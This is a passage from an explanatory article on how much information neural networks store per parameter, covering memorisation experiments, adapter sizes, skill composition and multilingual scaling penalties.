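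Labelling each useful biography with a special token at the start reduced the 20-fold loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, there was no loss compared with 100 exposures without junk. In real training data, a domain name such as wikipedia.org could serve as the label, and developers don't need to tell the model which labels mark useful text.

### Random strings

Morris and colleagues used even simpler material than biographies. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to specify and each string takes 704.

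Memorisation was measured by how much a trained model shortens the code for a string. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses about log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token to which the model assigns probability *p*. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so each one takes 11 bits. If training raises the probability of the correct token to 1/2, the token takes only 1 bit, and the model must store the other 10. The total saving over all the strings is the amount memorised. None of it can come from generalisation, because the strings have no pattern to learn.

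Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised small datasets completely, but on larger ones the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, memorised up to 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings. The ICML 2026 version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6, which is an average. Individual models with 16-bit parameters ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter.

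Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits added little capacity. Across the model sizes compared, the average rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably arises because Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. Morris and colleagues' models only had to learn the strings.

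Training time also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, using 2,048 strings per step. With a dataset just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model, each string came up more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that training beyond 1,000 exposures wouldn't raise their figure much. Neither group ran the other's test, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap between their results.

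Both figures are lower bounds on what the same networks could hold with better training. Morris and colleagues point out that training adjusts the weights step by step and may miss better settings. The plateau in their results shows that more data didn't help under their training procedure, but a better procedure still might.

Architecture also affects capacity, at least in small networks. In *Memory 2*, Liu (2026) trained networks to attach random labels to random inputs. A network with one hidden layer stored about 2.4 bits per parameter, and a linear model stored about 1. Replacing the ReLU with certain other functions raised the capacity. In the biography experiments, however, architecture made little difference after 1,000 exposures. It made more difference after 100, when GPT-2-type models stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA- and Mistral-type models, because one component of the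 LLaMA and Mistral types was harder to train.

Several measurements from 2026 are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) studies transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, and finds about 0.5 bits per parameter with one layer and about 1 with 12 layers. Its data were 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some far more common than others. While the 12-layer models trained, the most common sequence appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40.

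Nguyen and colleagues also measure memorization differently. They credit a model with all 100 bits of a sequence once it predicts 90% of them correctly, and with none before that. This can overstate the total, since a model with 90% accuracy may hold as little as 53 bits about a sequence. It can also understate the total, because partly learned sequences don't count. Their figures are therefore hard to compare directly with the 3.6 bits per parameter from code lengths.

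Code lengths can also mislead. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. An adapter for a smaller model of the same family measured zero on the largest dataset. That adapter had learned something, because training had shortened the code for unseen random strings from 1,068 bits to about 840. But the measure counts only savings below 704 bits, and no string's code had become that short when training stopped.

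The number of exposures a model needs to memorise a sequence isn't fixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that models which had already memorised many random sequences needed fewer repetitions to memorise new ones. When the researchers replaced the whole dataset with new sequences, their largest one-layer model memorised some of them after one exposure. The models forgot the original set in the process, so they had become faster at memorising but could not hold both sets.

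Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They attribute earlier findings that it does to short training and too little tuning. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise every fact in a dataset, tuning the training settings extensively and allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Each fact was a triple like "Paris, capital of, France", but with random contents. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts.

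This result doesn't break the counting limit, because Basareh and colleagues leave the embedding table out of their main parameter count. The table holds a separate list of numbers for each entity and relation, and in their experiments it grows with the number of facts. Suppose there are 10,000 facts, 10,000 possible answers and a width of 16. The facts contain about 133,000 bits. The network outside the table has about 3,300 parameters, or 106,000 bits even at 32 bits each, so the table must hold some of the information. Its 160,000 parameters provide plenty of room. The experiments show that the rest of the network can stay surprisingly small, but not that the total number of parameters can grow more slowly than the information in the facts.

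### Why most of the stored bits go unused

A model with 16-bit parameters that memorises 3.6 bits of data per parameter uses less than a quarter of its storage, and one that memorises 2 bits uses an eighth. Redundant weights explain only a little of this gap, since the freedom to reorder neurons without changing the model's output wastes few bits.

The quantisation results suggest a better explanation, which is that the last digits of a weight rarely change the model's answer. If a model keeps its facts after its weights are rounded to 8 bits, the digits that rounding removed can't have been essential for storing them. A neuron adds up many products, so a tiny change in one weight usually changes its output only slightly. The last digits can still be useful during training, because they let very small adjustments accumulate.

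The one-parameter sine model, by contrast, uses all of its bits, because every digit of its parameter determines a label. But the right value would be very hard to find by ordinary training, because a small adjustment that corrects one label can change many others. Liu saw a milder form of this problem when he used sine functions inside a network. Raising their frequency increased the network's capacity, but training became unstable if the frequency was too high. This suggests that training works best on networks that respond smoothly to small changes, and that these networks leave many bits unused. This idea doesn't explain the exact figures, and Liu lists the reason for his 2.4 bits as an open question.

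### Estimating a model's size from what it can recall

If larger models store more facts, the obscure facts a model can recall should give some indication of its size. This would be useful because developers of closed models generally don't publish their parameter counts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used a language model and public databases to help write 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The questions cover facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as when a little-known museum was founded or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on.

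Li estimates a model's size from its test score, without relying on a fixed number of bits per parameter. He fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The same line can convert a closed model's score into an estimated size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number active at a time, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

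To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Very few of the open models used to fit the line have more than 1 trillion parameters.

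Refusals add another error, because a refusal gets the same score as a lack of knowledge. Without extended reasoning, the estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

An earlier version of the paper had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two major problems:

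- That version subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often.
- At least 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC claim only that the method is very sensitive to such choices, not that this figure is right. Li replied with alternative scoring and calibration choices that give estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and reports ranges. The method may still be useful for rough comparisons,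 but its estimate for any single closed model deserves little confidence.

One of Li's other findings held up better, passing each of several tests that Sturb and LawrenceC ran on the original data. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. Scores on reasoning tests rose substantially over the same period. Better training methods thus don't seem to have increased the number of obscure facts that models can recall per parameter.

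This doesn't prove that the models are full, because they may have seen some facts too rarely to learn them. For institutions and places with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47%. Li attributes this gap to texts mentioning a famous bridge far more often than the year it opened.

### From bits to skills

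All of these experiments measure the storage of arbitrary material, such as random strings or facts that a model can't derive from anything else. But the number of examples a skill covers doesn't determine how many bits the skill needs. For example, a short program for addition can produce every answer in a table of a million random sums.

A model with 7 billion parameters that stores 2 bits in each can hold 14 billion bits. If each unrelated skill takes a megabyte, 1,750 skills fit, instead of the 14,000 that would fit if training could use all 16 bits of every parameter. If each skill takes only a kilobyte, 1.75 million fit. The assumed size of a skill changes the number that fit by a factor of 1,000, while the choice between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter changes it by less than a factor of 2.

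The capacity experiments don't measure this, and they don't show that training stores rules as efficiently as it stores facts. Morris and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, a model memorises particular examples less once it has filled its capacity and begins to generalise, so the same parameters can switch from storing examples to supporting generalisation.

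## What an additional task costs when tasks share structure

Dividing the bit budget by the bits one task needs gives the right count only if the tasks are unrelated. The figure of 1,750 skills came from dividing 14 billion bits by a megabyte per skill. But if 900 kilobytes of every skill are the same, perhaps because all the skills require English, the network has to store that part only once. Each skill then adds only 100 kilobytes, so nearly 17,500 skills fit.

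Information theorists call the general rule the chain rule. The first task costs its full length, and each later task costs only the bits that the earlier ones don't already supply:

$$C(T_1,\dots,T_k) \approx C(T_1) + C(T_2 \mid T_1) + \dots + C(T_k \mid T_1,\dots,T_{k-1})$$

If the tasks are unrelated, each term equals the number of bits that task would need on its own, and the total matches the one in the counting proof. The term for a task that follows entirely from earlier ones is close to zero.

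The sum is approximate, partly because a few extra bits mark where one program ends and the next begins. The total also depends on which solution to the first task the later ones build on. Suppose the first task is to add three particular pairs of numbers, and the second is to add any pair. A table of three answers might take 100 bits and a general addition program 1,000. The table is the shortest solution to the first task, but the second task still requires the addition program, which brings the total to 1,100 bits. Starting with the addition program solves both tasks in 1,000 bits.

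In the robotics paper *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shared control network takes up 2.7 megabytes, and each specialised task adds a 135-kilobyte file. Ten tasks therefore need about 4 megabytes, compared with 27 for ten separate networks. That is a reduction of 85%, although the paper reports about 92%.

### Translation among ten languages

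Ten languages form 90 directed pairs, since translating Finnish into French is a different task from translating French into Finnish. A designer could build a separate translator for each pair, or could give each language one encoder, which turns a sentence into a common internal representation, and one decoder, which turns that representation into a sentence in that language. Any encoder works with any decoder, so 20 components cover all 90 pairs.

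Suppose each component takes 50 megabytes. Ninety separate translators, with an encoder and a decoder each, need 9,000 megabytes, while the shared design needs 1,000. The cost of a pair depends on what the system already contains:

- English to French comes first and costs 100 megabytes.
- English to German then costs 50, because it needs only a German decoder.
- Finnish to French also costs 50, for a Finnish encoder.
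- Finnish to German is then free.

An eleventh language would add 20 pairs for 100 megabytes, or 5 megabytes per pair.

This design assumes that the common representation keeps everything that any decoder might need. Finnish and French both distinguish a singular "you" from a plural one, for instance, so the representation has to preserve the difference even though the English decoder rarely uses it. Knowledge about a particular language pair, such as the usual French equivalent of a Finnish idiom, would take extra parameter bits. The calculation shows only that a compact solution exists. Training may not find it, and learning many tasks together can make a model worse at some of them.

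### How much of a task a model already contains

Conditional task complexity applies the same reasoning to a trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write the saving in bits, which is the information that the weights θ contain about the task T, as:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

This saving can't be much larger than the length of the shortest description of the weights. Adding that description to a program that relies on the weights makes the program self-contained, so a self-contained program doesn't need to be much longer than the two combined.

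That limit applies to each task separately, not to the sum over tasks. In the translation example, the 1,000-megabyte system saves 100 megabytes on each of the 90 pairs, or 9,000 megabytes in total. The total exceeds the system's file size because it counts shared parts more than once. The English encoder, for example, counts toward all nine pairs that start from English.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated conditional complexity for three language models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. They used three tasks:

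- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.
- Translation from English to French, which they scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.
- IFEval, a set of requests with rules that a computer can check, such as using only lowercase letters.

They built short programs for these tasks in three ways. Some programs contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them when run. The model helps compress each batch of examples before training on it, so examples it can largely predict take few bits. Other programs contain the weights of an adapter, and the rest contain a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Program length includes the Python script and any examples, weights or prompt, but not the standard software libraries or the search that found the program.

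### Short programs and high scores

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the arithmetic problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score on these problems to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. In both programs, the Python script accounts for most of the bits, since it takes at least 2,800 bits for any of these methods. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

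Longer programs generally scored higher, but the gains diminished. For example, Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% on arithmetic with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on this. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, stored examples for medium ones and adapters for the longest.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. When Olmo3 7B had random weights, the best program they found for it solved 1.1% of the arithmetic problems. After pre-training, the best one solved 67.6%. But some of the programs for pretrained models were very large. SmolLM3's arithmetic score kept rising until the programs reached 50 billion bits, which is enough to replace every weight in the model.

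Post-training, the later stages that prepare a model for users, raised SmolLM3's best arithmetic score from 58.4% to 82.8%. It also greatly shortened the programs needed to reach high scores. Pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best arithmetic score and 25 million for its best IFEval score. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training data included training examples for both tasks, which may explain part of this drop.

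The information that these programs no longer supply is now in the weights, and counts toward the model's bit budget.

### Why the measured lengths are upper bounds

Each of these lengths is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist, and the bound can depend heavily on the method. Earlier researchers compressed the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model to about 1 bit per parameter, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The arithmetic training data take about 30 million bits. A program that stores the data and repeats the fine-tuning is therefore about 100 times shorter than one that stores the compressed changes.

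Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few stored parameters. This didn't help, but they can't tell whether their programs were already close to the minimum length or the combination was a poor one. They also can't measure I(T;θ) directly, because that requires the length of the shortest program that solves the task without a pretrained model, and nobody knows how to estimate that well.

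### Why 11,700 adaptations are not 11,700 tasks

The 151-kilobyte program is about 1.2 million bits long. A model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, so it could hold about 11,700 tasks of similar difficulty if each task needed a separate program of that length.

The division gives only the number of these programs that fit on a 1.75-gigabyte drive. Each program works only with an intact pretrained model, whose weights already contain most of what the task requires. A network that used all 14 billion bits for adaptation programs would have no pretrained weights left for them to adapt.

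The true number could be higher or lower. Once a model can do related tasks, many new ones, such as the later translation pairs, take far fewer than 1.2 million bits. But the model's existing abilities don't reduce the bits needed for a task that has nothing in common with them. Storing a directory of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers takes about 33 million bits, however good the model is at language.

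### Adapters with very few parameters

The small size of some adapters is further evidence that an additional task can be cheap. LoRA, the most common method, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The *rank* is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 8,192 parameters, compared with nearly 16.8 million weights in the matrix itself.

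The adapter size a task needs depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token, while reinforcement learning has it generate its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, apparently because they were running out of capacity.

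The explanation is that each attempt provides at most about 1 bit if the only feedback is whether the answer is right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store this even at 1 bit per parameter. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every token of the answer carries information. Thinking Machines Lab limits the argument to common "policy gradient" methods, since other kinds of reinforcement learning might get more information from each attempt.

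Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this much further. (John Morris also led the study that measured 3.6 bits per parameter.) Their method, TinyLoRA, works in three steps:

1. It finds the few directions in which each weight matrix has the largest effect, and freezes them.
2. It mixes these directions using fixed random matrices.
3. It trains only the coefficients of the random matrices, and lets many layers share the same coefficients.

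The trained part of the adapter has 13 coefficients at 16 bits each, which is 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning with this adapter brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%.

The size of the improvement is less clear because Morris and colleagues give two scores for the untrained model, 76% and 88.2%, the second taken from earlier work. The gain is 15 points by the first figure and at most about 4 by the second. The average score over six mathematics tests is more informative. Training 13 parameters raised it from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training 196 raised it to 53.2% and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters thus produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

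A 208-bit adapter can select at most 2^208 variants of the original model, all of which share the same 7.6 billion underlying weights. Llama models needed about ten times as many adapter parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer than smaller ones, as one would expect if larger models already contain more of what the task requires.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) later tested TinyLoRA on mathematics with ten models from four families. Because there were so few parameters to set, they could replace reinforcement learning with a direct search that tries different values and counts the correct answers. With up to four parameters, this search matched or beat reinforcement learning on average. On the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a version of the search that trained on each model's single most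 likely answer needed about 2,000 answers on average to pass the final score that reinforcement learning reached with 101,000. At 1 bit per answer, that is at most about 2,000 bits of feedback.

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and warned that their findings might not extend to other fields. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, added programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. They first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny adapters kept 84% to 97% of the performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, imitation gave about 10% higher rewards during training than training the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning. A short description of an adaptation can therefore be easier to find by training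 a larger adapter first.

### Whether small adapters add abilities

The main objection to this evidence is that tiny adapters bring out abilities a model already has and add almost nothing new. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for the arithmetic problems may already be in the weights, so that only the style of the answers has to change. Learning to write longer solutions, for example, may take few parameters and can improve scores considerably. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pre-training. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main reinforcement-learning experiments because Qwen's training data had already improved its mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning contributes.

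*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* tests the objection more directly by hiding random numbers in some training answers, which a model could learn only from the training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit numbers and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning with the same adapter stored none, because it can only reward answers that the model produces, and the model rarely or never produced the hidden numbers. Even without hidden numbers, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information about particular training examples as reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy on three-digit addition.

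The objection is therefore largely right about reinforcement learning with tiny adapters, but not about adapters in general, because a larger adapter can store new facts if its training data contain them. The counting argument also limits what a tiny adapter could add under any training method. Its 208 bits couldn't store ten random ten-digit telephone numbers, which take 332 bits.

Bringing out an ability a model already has can still change its behaviour a great deal. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses adapters of a handful to a few hundred parameters to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it. The robot's 7-billion-parameter model had already learned 130 tasks, so the adapter doesn't have to teach it to carry things. A low score before adaptation therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Vergara-Browne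 and colleagues suggest using I(T;θ) to judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier.

### Combining skills

Models can also handle more tasks by combining skills. If a model has *n* skills and a task requires *k* of them, the number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

With 100 skills, there are 161,700 combinations of three and about 75 million combinations of five. If each skill takes a megabyte, all 100 take 800 million bits. Storing every combination of three as a separate megabyte-sized task would take about 1.3 trillion bits.

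*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) treats complex skills as combinations of simpler ones. The counting proof still applies to such combinations. Once the skills and the method of combining them are fixed, so are the correct outputs for every combination, and no more parameter bits are needed to specify them. The same is true of the network that always computes all six ANDs of four inputs. The only new information is which skills to use, and naming three out of 100 takes about 17 bits, which a user can supply in the request.

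The saving depends on one method working for all combinations. If each combination of five skills needed even a kilobyte of its own exceptions, the exceptions would take about 600 billion bits, far more than the skills themselves. A model may also have every skill a task requires and still fail to combine them, so researchers study composition as something models may have to learn. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) considers learning it from examples, and *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) uses artificial training data based on a classification of skills.

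### Information from outside the parameters

A model's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so a prompt can supply bits that the parameters lack. The 100-bit file described earlier already holds ten unrelated answer keys. If the user includes an eleventh key in the prompt, a network that can look up answers in a supplied key can use it. In the counting proof, Alice would have to send Bob the eleventh key along with the parameters, and its 10 bits would count toward her message. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count a prompt toward the length of an adaptation program.

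A 10,000-token prompt can carry up to 170,000 bits, because each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can specify up to 17 bits. Ordinary text carries much less information that is new to the model, typically about 1 bit per token according to Thinking Machines Lab, or about 10,000 bits for a prompt of this length. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the user has to supply the information again in each new conversation.

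Retrieval systems automate this by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant passages to the prompt. The collection can be far larger than the model, because only a few passages have to fit in the prompt at a time. Tools such as calculators and databases go further by doing part of the work outside the model. A model with access to a telephone directory doesn't need to store any of the numbers. Its weights only have to encode how to write a correct query and use the result, and the same ability works for every entry.

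## What happens when one model is trained on more and more tasks

Shared structure reduces the capacity that each additional task needs, but most tasks still need some, so a model of fixed size that keeps learning tasks should eventually get worse at some of them. Multilingual language models are a good test of this because researchers can add languages gradually and measure the effect on every language in the same way.

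### The curse of multilinguality

In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues reported that adding languages to a model of fixed size first improves its performance and then worsens it. The early gains go mainly to languages with little text of their own, and the later losses appear even on tasks in a single language (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*). Researchers call this the *curse of multilinguality* and usually attribute it to limited capacity.

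In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models covering over 250 languages. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped languages with little text as much as enlarging their own datasets by up to 33%. Languages with plenty of text consistently did worse in multilingual models. As the datasets grew, adding other languages began to hurt both groups.

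A capacity shortage would produce this pattern, because a small dataset leaves room in the weights that a large one may use up. The largest of these models had 45 million parameters, which could store 11 to 20 megabytes at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

### How much larger the model has to be

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran a much larger study, with 774 training runs and models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their data covered more than 400 languages, and they measured results in 48. About 120 of the runs tested the number of languages directly, using mixtures of 4 to 50 languages with an equal amount of text from each. The following formula fitted the results well:

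$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^\phi}{N^\alpha} + B\frac{K^\psi}{D^\beta}$$

L is the loss on one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little data.

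The fitted values were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If the number of languages doubles while N and D stay the same, the parameter term rises by 8% and the data term falls by 3%. Adding a language therefore leaves less of the model's capacity for the others, but training on them together also lets the model learn each one from less text.

When the number of languages K doubles, a developer can keep the loss constant by increasing N and adjusting D so that both terms stay at their old values. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a later summary also titled *ATLAS*, put the requirement at 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much total data, which leaves each language with 83% as much text as before. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it nearly doubles. With four times as many languages, the model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the data.

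These figures describe an average language. Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much individual languages help or hinder each other, by comparing models trained on two languages with models trained on one. A score of zero means that the two-language model needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, so the second language makes no difference. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so adding a second language was a hindrance on average. They predicted most of these scores from fine-tuning runs, because measuring every pair directly would have taken too many experiments. Scores improved as models grew and worsened as training went on, which is consistent with languages competing for limited capacity.

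### When the penalty is small

Foroutan and colleagues found almost no penalty for adding languages. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and the rest divided among 25 to 400 other languages. When each language's share reflected how much text was available, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages had a larger share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

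This is fairly easy to reconcile with *ATLAS*, because the two studies divided text among languages differently. Foroutan and colleagues added languages in order from most text to least, so each new one contributed less than the last. *ATLAS* gave every language in a mixture the same share. The number of languages is a poor measure of the load on a model if most of them contribute very little text.

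The content of the text matters too. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) found no clear penalty when going from one language to four, but the French, German and Spanish texts were machine translations of the English ones, so the model had little new content to learn.

Small models seem more likely to get worse as tasks are added. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) added languages during post-training, and only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, clearly got worse. Its accuracy at making calls to other software peaked at four or five languages and then fell slightly, while the other task tested showed no clear decline. Models of the same family with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains.

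In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added parameters without adding much computation per token. They trained 64 models that varied in size, number of experts and number of languages. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the original 12, even though each language kept the same amount of training text. With 32 experts, this increase was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model.

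This is strong evidence that extra parameters reduce the penalty. It doesn't show that limited storage caused the penalty, because experts also reduce interference by letting different languages use different weights. An average can also hide declines in individual languages. In a representative case, Dag and colleagues found that the model was still worse on many of the original languages after the average loss had returned to its old level.

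### Skills learned in order of frequency

A language consists of many smaller skills, from spelling common words to recalling obscure facts. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they call quanta. A model either has a particular quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If each takes about the same number of parameters, this explains why loss falls smoothly as models grow:

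1. Rank the skills by how often text requires them, and suppose that the frequency of skill *k* is proportional to *k*^−(1+α). A relationship of this form is called a power law.
2. A model with the first *n* skills incurs some extra loss whenever the text requires one of the others. Its average extra loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks.
3. If each skill takes *b* parameters, a model with N parameters has room for *n* = N/*b* skills.

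Adding up the frequencies of the missing skills gives

$$L - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}$$

If α is 0.5, a model needs four times as many parameters to halve its extra loss. Each skill can appear suddenly while the average loss changes smoothly, because the average covers many skills.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. To identify skills in real language models, they used each prediction's *gradient*, the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the prediction's error fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. They grouped predictions with similar gradients and treated each group as one skill. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law, with an exponent that matched how loss falls as language models grow. They describe this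 finding as tentative.

### Whether every skill costs the same

Skills are unlikely to all take the same number of bits. A single fact, such as a person's birth city, takes only a few, while a general method for addition presumably takes far more. But the derivation gives the same result if rare skills take as many bits on average as common ones, with *b* as that average.

The result does change if rarer skills systematically need more parameters. Suppose the number of parameters needed for skill *k* grows as *k*^γ. The first *n* skills then need a number of parameters proportional to *n*^(1+γ), so the extra loss falls as N^(−α/(1+γ)). This is still a power law, so a smooth loss curve can't show that all skills need the same number of parameters. Measuring the skill frequencies separately can help, but that measurement depends on how well the gradient groups correspond to real skills.

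*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. The error may come from the model's assumption that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts the same exponent for parameters and training steps, which seems closer to published results. Both models fail when the frequency of skill *k* is proportional to 1/*k*, because they then predict an exponent of zero for parameters.

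### What the language results imply about sharing

The quantisation model also helps interpret the exponents in *ATLAS*. Suppose K languages have no skills in common and equal shares of the training data. Each language then gets N/K parameters, so its parameter term is proportional to (K/N)^α. This matches the term in the *ATLAS* formula when φ = α, and doubling the number of languages would require twice as many parameters. If all skills were shared, φ would be zero and no extra parameters would be needed.

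The actual figure of 1.18 times as many parameters corresponds to φ/α of about 0.24, so languages are much closer to sharing everything than to sharing nothing, at least in mixtures of up to 50 languages. This ratio is only indirect evidence about bits, because it comes from a formula fitted to losses and nobody measured how much information each language added to the weights.

### Other reasons for poor results

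A model that gets worse as it takes on more tasks may not be short of capacity. Other problems can have the same effect, but they respond to different changes:

- If capacity is short, a larger model trained on the same data loses less from the added tasks.
- If a task has too little data, more examples of that task help even when the model stays the same size.
- If the tasks' gradients conflict, a different training method may find better weights for the same model and data.
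- If the model has forgotten an earlier task, mixing some of that task's data back into training restores it.

Larger models usually do better at everything, so a test for a capacity shortage has to check whether the gap between models trained on few tasks and models trained on many shrinks as both grow. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images. With a fixed amount of data and computation per language, adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks. A larger multilingual model then beat the smaller models trained on one or four languages. Extra parameters can therefore make up for the loss, but showing that the penalty for adding languages had shrunk would require a larger model trained on fewer languages. Longpre and colleagues compared multilingual models with single-language models of the same size and found that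 the penalty did shrink as models grew.

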